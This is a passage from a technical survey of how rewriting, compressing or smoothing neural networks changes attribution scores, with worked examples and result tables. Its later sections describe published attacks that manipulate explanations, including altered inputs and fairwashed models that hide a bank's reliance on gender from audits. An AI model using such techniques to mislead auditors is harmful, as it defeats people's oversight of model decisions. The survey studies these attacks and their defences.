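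| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Shapley value | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1.5, 0.25) | (2.25, 0) | (1.88, 0.13) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (2.4, 0.6) | (3, 0) | (2.7, 0.3) |
| z-plus | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |

LRP-0 gives the same scores for A, B and C because it equals gradient times input on a ReLU network. The z-plus scores differ because the rule drops negative contributions. In A the output is 1 + 2, so x2 receives 1 directly and the ReLU receives 2. Under LRP-0, the ReLU passes 3 to x1 and −1 to x2, which cancels the 1 that x2 already has. The z-plus rule passes the whole 2 to x1, so x2 keeps its 1. In B the ReLU is off and x1 receives everything. In C the z-plus scores equal the Shapley values, as they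 do whenever neither input is negative, but someone choosing between three exact formulas would not normally consider this.

Some conversions leave attributions unchanged under nearly every rule. If we multiply a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the function stays the same. Armenta and Jodoin derive this in *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) from a more general theorem that algebraically isomorphic networks compute the same function. The LRP-0, gamma, z-plus and DeepLIFT scores don't change either, because each contribution is scaled by the same factor as the sum it belongs to. The epsilon rule is the exception, because ε stays fixed. For a unit with z = 3 and ε = 1, scaling by c = 10 raises the fraction of relevance passed on from 0.75 to 0.97.

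### Ties and shifted inputs

At a kink, automatic differentiation can give different gradients for networks that compute the same function. At (1, 1), the two arguments of the maximum are equal. Automatic differentiation normally sets the ReLU's slope to 0 when its input is 0, which gives (0, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for C. None of these results is correct, because the function has no gradient at this point.

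Integrated Gradients usually avoids the problem because isolated points on the line have no weight in the average. Here the entire line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the tie, so software again returns a different attribution for each of the three rewrites, although the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5) for all of them. Ties are common when max pooling follows a ReLU layer and all the pooled values are zero, but these are harmless because the ReLUs below are off and block the gradient, whichever value the software picks as the largest.

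If the conversion changes what the inputs mean, the baseline needs converting too. For example, image software often subtracts an average from each pixel before passing it to the network, and a developer may move that subtraction into or out of the first layer. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) reports that such a shift leaves gradients unchanged but changes the attributions from Integrated Gradients.

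We can see why by replacing x1 in the example network G with u1 = x1 − 1:

ReLU(ReLU(u1) − ReLU(x2))

The input (3, 1) becomes (2, 1), and the gradient is still (1, −1). With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients now gives (2, −1) instead of (1.5, −0.5). The scores change because zero in the new coordinates is the old point (1, 0). The old baseline is now (−1, 0), and using it restores the original scores. Gradient times input also changes, from (3, −1) to (2, −1), because it always measures a feature's value from zero.

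### The twin of G

Sundararajan and colleagues used G and an equivalent network to show that DeepLIFT and LRP can lack implementation invariance. The twin subtracts 1 in the output unit instead of the first hidden unit:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

When x1 is at least 1, ReLU(x1) − 1 equals ReLU(x1 − 1), so both networks give the same output. When x1 is below 1, the value entering the output unit is zero or negative in both networks, so both return 0.

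| Method at (3, 1) | G | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias left out | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| z-plus | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With the Rescale rule, the position of the bias determines which features' scores it affects. In G, the bias lowers the first hidden unit's multiplier to 2/3, which reduces only the score of x1. In the twin, the value entering the output unit rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the output unit's multiplier is 1/2, which halves the scores of both features.

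LRP-0 gives the two networks different attributions only if its denominators omit the bias. When they include it, the bias receives −1 and the features receive (3, −1) in both networks. When they omit it, the bias's −1 goes to the features instead. In G it all goes to x1, the only feature that enters the unit with the bias, whereas in the twin the two features share it.

Published LRP formulas treat the bias differently. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) counts it as an extra input that absorbs relevance, while the formula in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) omits it. Anyone who relies on LRP-0 being invariant should therefore check how their software treats the bias.

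Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which holds for slopes but not for the finite differences that DeepLIFT and LRP use. Finite differences break the rule only where several routes through the network meet. Along a single chain of units they multiply correctly, because each intermediate change appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and so cancels. With only one feature, any complete method must assign it the whole change in output, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attribution. G, which has two features whose routes meet in a ReLU, is close to the smallest possible counterexample.

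### Folding batch normalization into a neighbouring layer

The most common exact conversion removes batch normalization. After training, this operation is a fixed scaling and shift:

BN(x) = s(x − μ) + β

Here μ is a stored average, s is a learned scale divided by a stored standard deviation, and β is a learned shift. If the operation follows a linear layer with weights w and bias b, the two combine into one layer:

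w′ = s·w

b′ = s(b − μ) + β

If it comes before the linear layer, the combined layer has

w′ = w·s

b′ = b + w(β − sμ), added up over the layer's inputs

In the second case, a single bias cannot always replace the shift, as Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. Convolutional layers often pad the image with zeros, which the original network adds after the shift. Suppose the normalization adds 1 to every value and a 3 × 3 filter then sums nine neighbouring values. The shift contributes 9 in the middle of the image, 6 at an edge and 4 in a corner.

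DenseNets, whose layers pass their outputs to many later layers, put a ReLU between the normalization and the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues first exchange the normalization and the ReLU. Let z = μ − β/s, the value at which BN(x) is zero. Then

ReLU(BN(x)) = BN(max(x, z)) if s is positive

ReLU(BN(x)) = BN(min(x, z)) if s is negative

The normalization now sits next to the linear layer and folds into it as before. (The formula printed in the paper compares x with −z when s is negative, which works only if z is 0.)

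This exchange preserves the function, but it can change even LRP-0. Take ReLU(x1 − 2) + x2 at (1, 3). The ReLU outputs 0, so LRP-0 gives (0, 3). After the exchange, the function becomes max(x1, 2) − 2 + x2. The new unit outputs 2, even though x1 has no influence on it at this point. LRP normally passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, so x1 now gets a score of 2 and the bias gets −2. LRP-0 no longer matches gradient times input because the flat part of max(x, 2) is at 2 instead of 0.

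Ordinary folding does not affect LRP-0 scores as long as the biases are in the denominators, but it can reverse z-plus scores. Suppose a linear layer computes x1 − x2 and the normalization multiplies the result by −1. At (1, 3) the layer gives −2 and the output is 2. Before folding, the z-plus rule passes the relevance of 2 back to the linear layer, where x1 makes the only positive contribution, so the scores are (2, 0). After folding, the layer computes x2 − x1 and the scores are (0, 2). The folded version correctly treats x2's contribution as positive, since raising x2 raises the output. The unfolded version gets this wrong because z-plus uses the sign of each contribution before the normalization reverses it.

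Folding in a shift can also change the relevance scores. If a layer computes x + 1 and the normalization subtracts 1, the output at x = 2 is 2. Before folding, the bias of +1 receives a third of the relevance and x scores 1.33, but after folding there is no bias and x scores 2.

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared folding batch normalization with skipping it during the backward pass. On convolutional networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, the folded heatmaps looked better to them. On fully connected networks with normalization, both methods produced unusable maps that highlighted the centre of the image whatever the digit. They judged the maps by eye, expecting them to trace the object, so the comparison is about plausibility.

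Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on 50 ImageNet classes, using up to 640 photographs from each. The first three columns of numbers below show how far the class score fell on average as they blurred regions in order of relevance. The last three show the share of relevance inside the box around the labelled object. Each cell gives the value before and after folding. Higher values are better in all six columns. The mixed rule uses epsilon in the fully connected layers and z-plus in the convolutional ones.

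| Network | Score drop, z-plus | Score drop, alpha-beta | Score drop, mixed | In box, z-plus | In box, alpha-beta | In box, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
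| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

DenseNet-121 improved most, and its scores became far more stable under small changes to the image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, relevance moved towards the object, but the ranking of regions was hardly any better at showing what the output depends on. EfficientNet-B0, which has curved activations and is not piecewise linear, did worse in several cases. DenseNet's maps for different classes became more alike after folding. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps concentrating on the same object, though it could also mean that the maps contain less information about the class.

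Folding can also change the best settings for the gamma rule. Pahde and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of γ values on a VGG-13, with and without folding. Folding strongly affected which γ worked best in the lowest layers, as measured by the score drop. Someone who folds a network after tuning the gamma rule should tune it again.

### Splitting a ReLU network into two increasing parts

Conversion can also be a deliberate step in computing an explanation. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as a difference of two networks without negative weights. Both parts are monotone, meaning that they never fall when one of their inputs rises, and both are convex. The conversion rests on the identity

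ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Each value in the network becomes a pair (p, q) that stands for p − q. Split the weights in the same way, W = W⁺ − W⁻, with no negative entries in either part. The two streams then pass through a layer as follows:

p_new = W⁺p + W⁻q

q_new = W⁻p + W⁺q

At a ReLU, p becomes max(p, q) and q stays as it is. Biases split into positive and negative parts too.

For G at (3, 1), start with p = (3, 1) and q = (0, 0). The first hidden unit becomes the pair (3, 1), where the 1 comes from the bias, and the second becomes (1, 0). The output unit becomes (3, 2), and 3 − 2 = 1. Written as functions, the two parts are

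max(x1, 1, x2 + 1) and max(x2, 0) + 1

These are the two maxima in the MaxOut form of G, each with 1 added.

SplitLRP applies LRP to the first part only. No contributions cancel in that part, so LRP-0 and z-plus give the same scores, which are (3, 0) for G. The negative effect of x2 is in the second part, where x2 and the bias each score 1. Subtracting these from the first part's scores would give (3, −1) for the inputs and −1 for the bias, the same as LRP-0 gives for the original network.

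The scores also depend on how we split the input. The pair p = (4, 2) and q = (1, 1) represents the same point, but SplitLRP then gives 4 to x1 through p and 1 to x2 through q. Zimmermann and Loho subtract the q scores from the p scores in their combined maps, which here gives (4, −1) instead of (3, 0). The freedom to choose the split is useful in practice because, without cancellation, the values in a deep network grow very large. Zimmermann and Loho keep them in range by rescaling the streams and correcting their difference to match the original network. Their tests of SplitLRP also use a simpler rule for max pooling that does not preserve monotonicity or convexity.

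The method was tested on 566 photographs with outlined objects. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Pixel flipping measures how far the class score falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, up to 20 per cent of the image. Higher values are better in every column.

| Network and method | Pointing game | Relevance on the object | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
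| VGG16, SplitLRP | 0.871 | 0.588 | 1.473 |
| VGG16, gamma rule | 0.680 | 0.615 | 1.918 |
| VGG16, random scores | 0.458 | 0.425 | 1.585 |
| ResNet18, SplitLRP | 0.587 | 0.506 | 0.697 |
| ResNet18, gamma rule | 0.852 | 0.656 | 1.737 |
| ResNet18, random scores | 0.440 | 0.425 | 1.067 |

Zimmermann and Loho describe SplitLRP's faithfulness on VGG16 as competitive, but it did worse than random scores at pixel flipping on both VGG16 and ResNet18. It located the object more often than the gamma rule on VGG16 and less often on ResNet18. The VGG16 comparison uses maps from different layers, a late layer for SplitLRP and the input for the gamma rule.

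Another of their methods, SplitCAM, combines the split activations with modified gradients and did much better. On VGG16 its best pointing score was 0.938, against 0.887 for the best established method, and on ResNet18 it practically tied with the best established one.

SplitLRP's weak results may come from the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in z-plus maps. As in z-plus, every fraction in SplitLRP is non-negative, so its maps could lose information about the class in the same way.

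### Rewriting clustering models as networks

Some models that are not neural networks turn out to be piecewise linear. The k-means method sorts data into clusters by assigning each point to the nearest of several centres. Kauffmann and colleagues measure the evidence for cluster c by how much farther away the nearest competing centre is, in squared distance:

f(x) = the smallest value of ‖x − m_k‖² − ‖x − m_c‖² over all k other than c

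where m_k is the centre of cluster k. The squares of x cancel in each difference, which leaves a linear function:

2(m_c − m_k)·x + ‖m_k‖² − ‖m_c‖²

The model is therefore a linear layer followed by a minimum. With centres at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the evidence for the first cluster is min(16 − 8x1, 4 − 4x2). At (1, 0) this is min(8, 4) = 4, so the third cluster is the nearest competitor, and small changes to the input affect the evidence only through x2. Kauffmann and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth version, then use LRP to divide the evidence among the competitors and then among the features.

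An advantage of this form is that it gives each competing cluster a separate score. For example, in the explanation of a handwritten 0, the part for the cluster of 1s was a vertical bar. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States*, from 2022, applies the method to share prices in the S&P 500 and notes that its main inconvenience is needing a separate network for each cluster.

Kauffmann and colleagues compared their explanation method with four simpler ones on handwritten digits by replacing the highest-scoring pixels first. Their method did better than the squared gradient and gradient times input, but worse than a version of Integrated Gradients and a local linear fit. Those two had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test, and they took much longer to compute.

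A second experiment clustered messages from 20 mailing lists. The clusters made sense even though only 45 per cent of the messages came from their cluster's main list. The explanations showed that messages from different lists were grouped together because they shared words such as "evidence" and "court".

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the closest training points, so its output is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is useless. Their network computes a distance-like score with the same sign as the vote, and an explanation takes about as much computation as two runs of the classifier. The conversion preserves every decision but not the output values,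 so it does not preserve the function for someone asking how strong the vote was.

### The dispute over invariance

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends implementation invariance by arguing that scores without it may carry information about the architecture. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) likewise argues that such scores may reflect unimportant parts of the model's structure instead of its decision surface. The property also narrows the choice of method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman that only path methods, such as Integrated Gradients, and averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, combine implementation invariance with completeness, linearity and a score of zero for every feature that does not affect the function's output.

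You et al. found that the problem extends to the multiplications inside transformers. Their example is the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), with an LRP rule that divides relevance equally between two factors. Computing (x1·x2)·x3 gives the scores (6, 6, 12), and computing x1·(x2·x3) gives (12, 6, 6). This dependence on where the programmer put the brackets is hard to defend. Setting any one input to zero removes the whole output of 24, so the function gives no reason to favor x1 or x3.

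Kauffmann and colleagues, who convert clustering models and classifiers into neural networks, take the opposite view, arguing that a network's layers make explanations faster to compute and more detailed. But a method can use the layers and still produce scores that depend only on the function the network computes. For example, LRP-0 works backward through a ReLU network layer by layer and returns gradient times input, and ExactLine uses the layers to compute Integrated Gradients exactly.

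Kauffmann and colleagues' own work also complicates the idea that LRP describes the actual computation. For a version of k-means that measures similarity with a curved function, they give two equivalent networks and choose the larger one because its first layer is linear. The clustering software runs neither network, and the explanation depends on a structure they chose for the sake of the explanation.

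A better argument against invariance comes from cases where the computation itself matters, such as a lender's network for f(x1, x2) = x1 in which a protected characteristic, x2, enters every hidden unit and then cancels:

[ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)] − [ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)]

Invariant methods such as Integrated Gradients give x2 a score of zero, but at the input (3, 1) the z-plus rule gives scores of (2.25, 0.75), which shows that the network uses x2.

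The size of that score means little, however, because whoever supplies the network can set it almost at will. If we replace x2 with 10·x2 in both brackets, x2 still cancels and the function is still x1, but the z-plus score of x2 rises to 2.31. The rule can also miss a feature that the network uses. In G, x2 lowers the output but gets a score of zero. An auditor who needs to know whether a network uses a feature should look at the weights and hidden units, which show this directly.

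Converting every network to a standard form before explaining it would be a compromise. Pahde and colleagues call their folded network the canonical form, but folding only removes differences in batch normalization. G and its twin contain no batch normalization, so folding leaves their DeepLIFT scores different. The theorem that two hidden layers are enough doesn't supply a standard form either, because the same maximum has several two-layer formulas.

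Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which attribution is correct usually ill-posed, because each method keeps some properties and gives up others. They ask researchers to report the choices behind their scores, including the rule for passing relevance backward. If that rule is not invariant, researchers also have to specify the network's form: whether they folded the batch normalization, how they wrote each maximum, and where they put the biases.

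## Converting a network approximately

In practice, most conversions change a network's function slightly. A developer may round the weights, delete some of them or train a smaller network to imitate the original, then check that the outputs have hardly changed. This check does not cover attributions, because many of them depend on the function's slopes, and two functions can have nearly the same outputs everywhere while their slopes differ.

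### Small waves with steep sides

Let T(u) be a triangle wave that rises from 0 to e with slope 1, falls back to 0 with slope −1, and repeats. Adding T(x1) to a network's function changes the output by at most e. However small e is, it also changes the slope in x1 by 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kinks. Gradient times input for x1 therefore changes by x1 or −x1.

This particular wave changes the Integrated Gradients score of x1 by only T(x1) − T(x1′), which is at most e in size, because the wave's rising and falling sides cancel along the line from the baseline.

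The cancellation fails if the line never crosses from one side of the wave to the other. Take F = (x1 + x2)/2 with a zero baseline, and add

T(x1 − x2 + e/2)

On the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (a, a), x1 − x2 is always 0, so the wave stays halfway up a rising side. Its slopes are 1 in x1 and −1 in x2 along the whole line. Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by a, so the scores change by a and −a, whatever the value of e. Completeness still holds because the two changes cancel.

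A Shapley value with a fixed baseline can't move this far, because it is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. If every output moves by at most e, each difference moves by at most 2e, and so does their average.

The table shows the effect at (1, 1) for e = 0.01.

| | Original function | With the wave added |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.005 |
| Gradient times input | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
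| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 0.5 in both functions, although Integrated Gradients now gives x2 a negative score in the second.

This example needs only one tooth of the wave, which takes three ReLUs. The tooth affects Integrated Gradients only for inputs near the diagonal. At (3, 1), where the line crosses the wave, the score of x1 changes by at most 1.5e.

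Such waves are impossible if slopes can change only gradually. Suppose two functions never differ by more than e, and the slope of their difference changes by at most M per unit of distance. If that slope is a positive number s at some point, it stays positive for a distance of s/M on either side, and the difference rises by at least s²/M over that stretch. The difference can rise by at most 2e, so s is at most √(2eM). ReLU networks have no such M, because their slopes jump at kinks.

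### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Softplus is a smooth curve that approximates ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

The sharpness parameter β sets how tightly the curve bends at zero. Softplus differs most from ReLU at z = 0, by about 0.69/β. Its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and, according to *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), changes by at most β/4 per unit of z. A large β therefore gives nearly the same outputs as ReLU, and nearly the same slopes except close to a kink.

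For the example network G at (3, 1), β = 10 leaves the output at 1.00 and the gradient at (1.00, −1.00). With β = 1, the output is 1.18 and the gradient is (0.61, −0.51). Near the border at (3, 2), even β = 10 visibly changes the gradient. It is about (0.73, −0.73) at (3, 1.9), where G has (1, −1), and about (0.27, −0.27) at (3, 2.1), where G has (0, 0).

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used softplus both to attack explanations and to defend them. Their attack searches for a barely visible change to an image that leaves the network's output almost the same but turns the attribution map into a chosen target. It minimises

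‖new map − target map‖² + γ · ‖new output − old output‖²

where γ sets the balance between the two aims. Gradient descent on the first term requires the rate at which the slopes change, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore ran the search on a softplus copy with a large β and tested the resulting image on the original ReLU network.

The attack was tested on six methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z-plus rule, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. In one case, an altered photograph of a dog produced the attribution map of a cat. The manipulated maps closely matched their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures. For the gradient, the manipulated map still correctly lists the network's slopes at the altered image.

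One defence against manipulated inputs is to compute the explanation on a softplus copy of the network with a β of about 1. For two inputs with the same output, the direction of the copy's gradient provably differs by at most βC times the distance between them, measured along the surface of equal output. The constant C depends on the weights and may be large, so a smaller β helps but doesn't guarantee stability. In experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps. This protected the maps about as well as SmoothGrad but required one backward pass instead of the usual 10 to 50. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful. However, the scores describe the softplus copy, which at this β can be a noticeably different function from the original network.

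### Models altered to change their explanations

A model's supplier can alter its attributions by changing the model instead of the inputs. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that the supplier can do this without changing any prediction on real data. They assume that the data lie on a surface whose dimension, d, is far smaller than the number of features, D. Predictions on the data determine the model's slopes along that surface, but the supplier can choose the other D − d slopes freely. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the altered gradient and any chosen target is at most d/D. They prove similar results for gradient times input and for LRP with the epsilon rule.

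Their credit example needs only arithmetic. A bank scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 or −1. It then adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 × income, and changes the score to

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The last term is zero for every real applicant. For a man with an income of 1, gradient times input was (0.9, 0.1, 0) and is now (0.9, 400.1, −400). Gender's score is unchanged, but the scores of the two financial features are now far larger in magnitude. Those two scores still sum to 0.1, so someone who knows that income and taxes are linked can undo the trick.

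The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives the same altered scores because the model is linear. The 2e limit doesn't apply here because it requires the outputs to agree on every mixture of input and baseline. One of those mixtures is an applicant who has an income but pays no tax, and the two models differ enormously on that applicant. Checking a converted network only on ordinary data can miss such differences.

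Anders and colleagues trained copies of image networks to match the originals' outputs while producing attribution maps that matched a target shaped like the number 42. On clothing pictures, digits and small photographs, the copies' maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. In the credit example, this gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models. Real data requires estimating the surface, from each input's nearest neighbours or with another neural network. The estimation took 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues describe ImageNet as an expensive and challenging case.

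### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes weights or whole filters from a trained network and then usually retrains what is left. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to a VGG16 trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They compared Grad-CAM maps before and after compression, evaluating each network only on images it classified correctly.

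They also tested a remedy called attribution matching, which penalizes any difference between the new map and the original network's map during retraining. In the table, arrows go from ordinary compression to compression with matching. Overlap measures how well the map separates the object from the background, and the last column is the percentage of maps whose highest point lies on the object.

| Network | Weights | Prediction quality | Overlap | Highest point on object |
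|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 million | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
| Distillation | 0.29 million | 76.91 → 80.86 | 78.74 → 88.06 | 67.26 → 79.12 |
| Pruning whole filters | 3.27 million | 83.76 → 89.07 | 79.98 → 88.34 | 75.29 → 81.08 |
| Pruning single weights | 0.53 million | 87.42 → 89.96 | 84.13 → 88.45 | 75.43 → 79.25 |

The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.79 after pruning individual weights and 0.56 after distillation. Maps from the z-plus rule also got worse after distillation, and their overlap fell from 85.29 to 79.60.

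Park and colleagues conclude that compression distorts attributions, but the compressed networks also predicted less well. A distilled network starts from random weights, so it need not use the same evidence as its teacher. If a compressed network now relies on the background, an attribution map that has moved off the object may be correct.

Attribution matching needs caution for a related reason. Its training objective has the same form as the one Anders and colleagues used to plant the number 42, with one term for the outputs and one for the map. The network's maps therefore resemble the original's partly because it was trained to make them match. Some evidence suggests a deeper change, since matching also improved the predictions and the z-plus maps, which it did not target directly.

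Results on localisation differ across later studies of pruning. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) found that the overlap between convolutional networks' attribution maps and objects stayed the same or increased as accuracy fell.

Tests of how the output responds to removing pixels are more informative, and their results depend on the pruning method. On medical images, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that faithfulness stayed fairly stable at every level of gradient-based pruning. Pruning the smallest weights made both faithfulness and accuracy collapse at high levels. With random pruning, faithfulness was close to zero almost from the start. The results also depend on the attribution method. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) found that gradient maps became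 more faithful with light to moderate pruning, most of all at about 20 per cent, while Integrated Gradients maps improved only with moderate to heavier pruning.

A more confident network gets a higher insertion score from the same ranking, so comparing such scores between two networks can mislead. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which pruned an image transformer, distillation raised the insertion score's lead over random maps by 0.05 at 70 per cent sparsity. Dividing the insertion score by the network's confidence reversed the result, with the pruned network scoring slightly worse than the original.

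### Quantization

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, for example as one of 256 values (8 bits) or 16 values (4 bits). The local linear model is a product of weight matrices, so small rounding errors change it only slightly as long as the activation pattern stays the same. If the pattern changes, the slopes can change sharply. Suppose rounding changes the output unit's weight of −1 in G to −0.9. At (3, 1) the gradient changes from (1, −1) to (1, −0.9). At (3, 2.1) the output rises only from 0 to 0.11, but the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (1, −0.9) because the output unit has switched on. The Integrated Gradients attributions at that point change less, from (0, 0) to about (0.30, −0.19).

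A ReLU network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, and every exact method still works on it. But rounding the values that pass between layers turns the function into a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so software has to use a substitute for the gradient.

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, rounded only the weights of five image networks, to 8 and 4 bits. They tested the networks on two small tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, and explained the predictions with Grad-CAM and LIME. They measured how similar each attribution map stayed to the full-precision map, using correlation, and how faithful it was to the network that produced it. The table gives faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

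| Network | Grad-CAM: correlation at 8, 4 bits | Grad-CAM: faithfulness at full, 8, 4 bits | LIME: correlation at 8, 4 bits | LIME: faithfulness at full, 8, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977, 0.975 | 0.368, 0.368, 0.364 | 0.987, 0.984 | 0.110, 0.097, 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.982, 0.958 | 0.341, 0.341, 0.337 | 0.963, 0.831 | 0.425, 0.406, 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878, 0.715 | 0.263, 0.266, 0.254 | 0.825, 0.556 | 0.127, 0.086, 0.086 |
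| MobileNetV2 | 0.811, 0.748 | 0.312, 0.332, 0.293 | 0.384, 0.284 | 0.056, 0.153, 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670, 0.593 | 0.243, 0.309, 0.291 | 0.228, 0.109 | 0.156, 0.179, 0.141 |

Attribution maps can change a lot without becoming less faithful. EfficientNet-B0 is the only one of the five networks with curved activations. Quantization changed the network, and its Grad-CAM maps changed as a result, more than those of the other four. The new maps were still more faithful to the quantized network than the old maps had been to the original.

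Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization preserves faithfulness. The Grad-CAM results support this well, but the LIME results support it less well, since LIME's score fell by a fifth on VGG19 at 4 bits and by a third on ResNet18. LIME samples randomly, so its maps can also vary when the network hasn't changed, and quantization may not explain all of the low correlations.

When quantization changed a correct prediction, the old and new Grad-CAM maps were negatively correlated on average, so the image regions behind the prediction usually changed too.

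Anyone explaining a deployed network should compute the attribution on the quantized version, because the full-precision map describes a different network. The correlations indicate how misleading that map would be as a substitute.

### Linear stand-ins for transformers

A transformer has no linear regions, but freezing some of its factors at their values for one input gives a simpler stand-in, as in Golden's linear map. To compute attributions, one can treat these factors as constants in the backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this for the language model Llama 3.1:

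| Part of the model | Ordinary computation | Treatment in the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | x divided by its overall size | the size is a constant |
| Swish activation | z · sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) is a constant |
| Attention | weighted sum of values from other words | the attention weights are constants |
| Gate | product u·v of two signals | each signal gets half the usual gradient |

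The halving is needed because gradient times input counts a product u·v twice, once for u and once for v. Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule keeps the total of the scores the same from layer to layer.

Freezing sigmoid(z) replaces the activation's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, as LRP-0 does. In a ReLU network, the slope equals this ratio, so the same procedure gives the exact local linear model.

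The stand-in preserves every intermediate value and the output at that one input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that each replacement changes only the gradient calculation. *DifFRACT* (2026) freezes attention and normalization in an image generator and adds a stored correction so that the attention outputs match the original's to floating-point precision.

Freezing hides how the constants themselves depend on the input:

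- *Activation.* At z = −2, the true slope of Swish is −0.09, while the frozen coefficient is +0.12, so even the sign is wrong.
- *Normalization.* Making the whole input 1 per cent larger leaves the normalized values practically unchanged, but the stand-in's output grows by 1 per cent.
- *Attention.* Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two words with values 10 and 0, and a third word controls the split. Strengthening the third word's signal would change the output, but it gets no credit for directing attention.

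The scores are therefore unreliable as a description of local behaviour. Their main use is to predict the effect of a larger change, the kind made in activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its value from another prompt, and records how the final output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's output by the gradient of the final output with respect to it.

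*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with the coefficient from an LRP-style backward pass. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper tests it on 100 pairs of prompts that require the model to work out which of two people received an object. The table gives the correlation with true activation patching, first for the ordinary gradient and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

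| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
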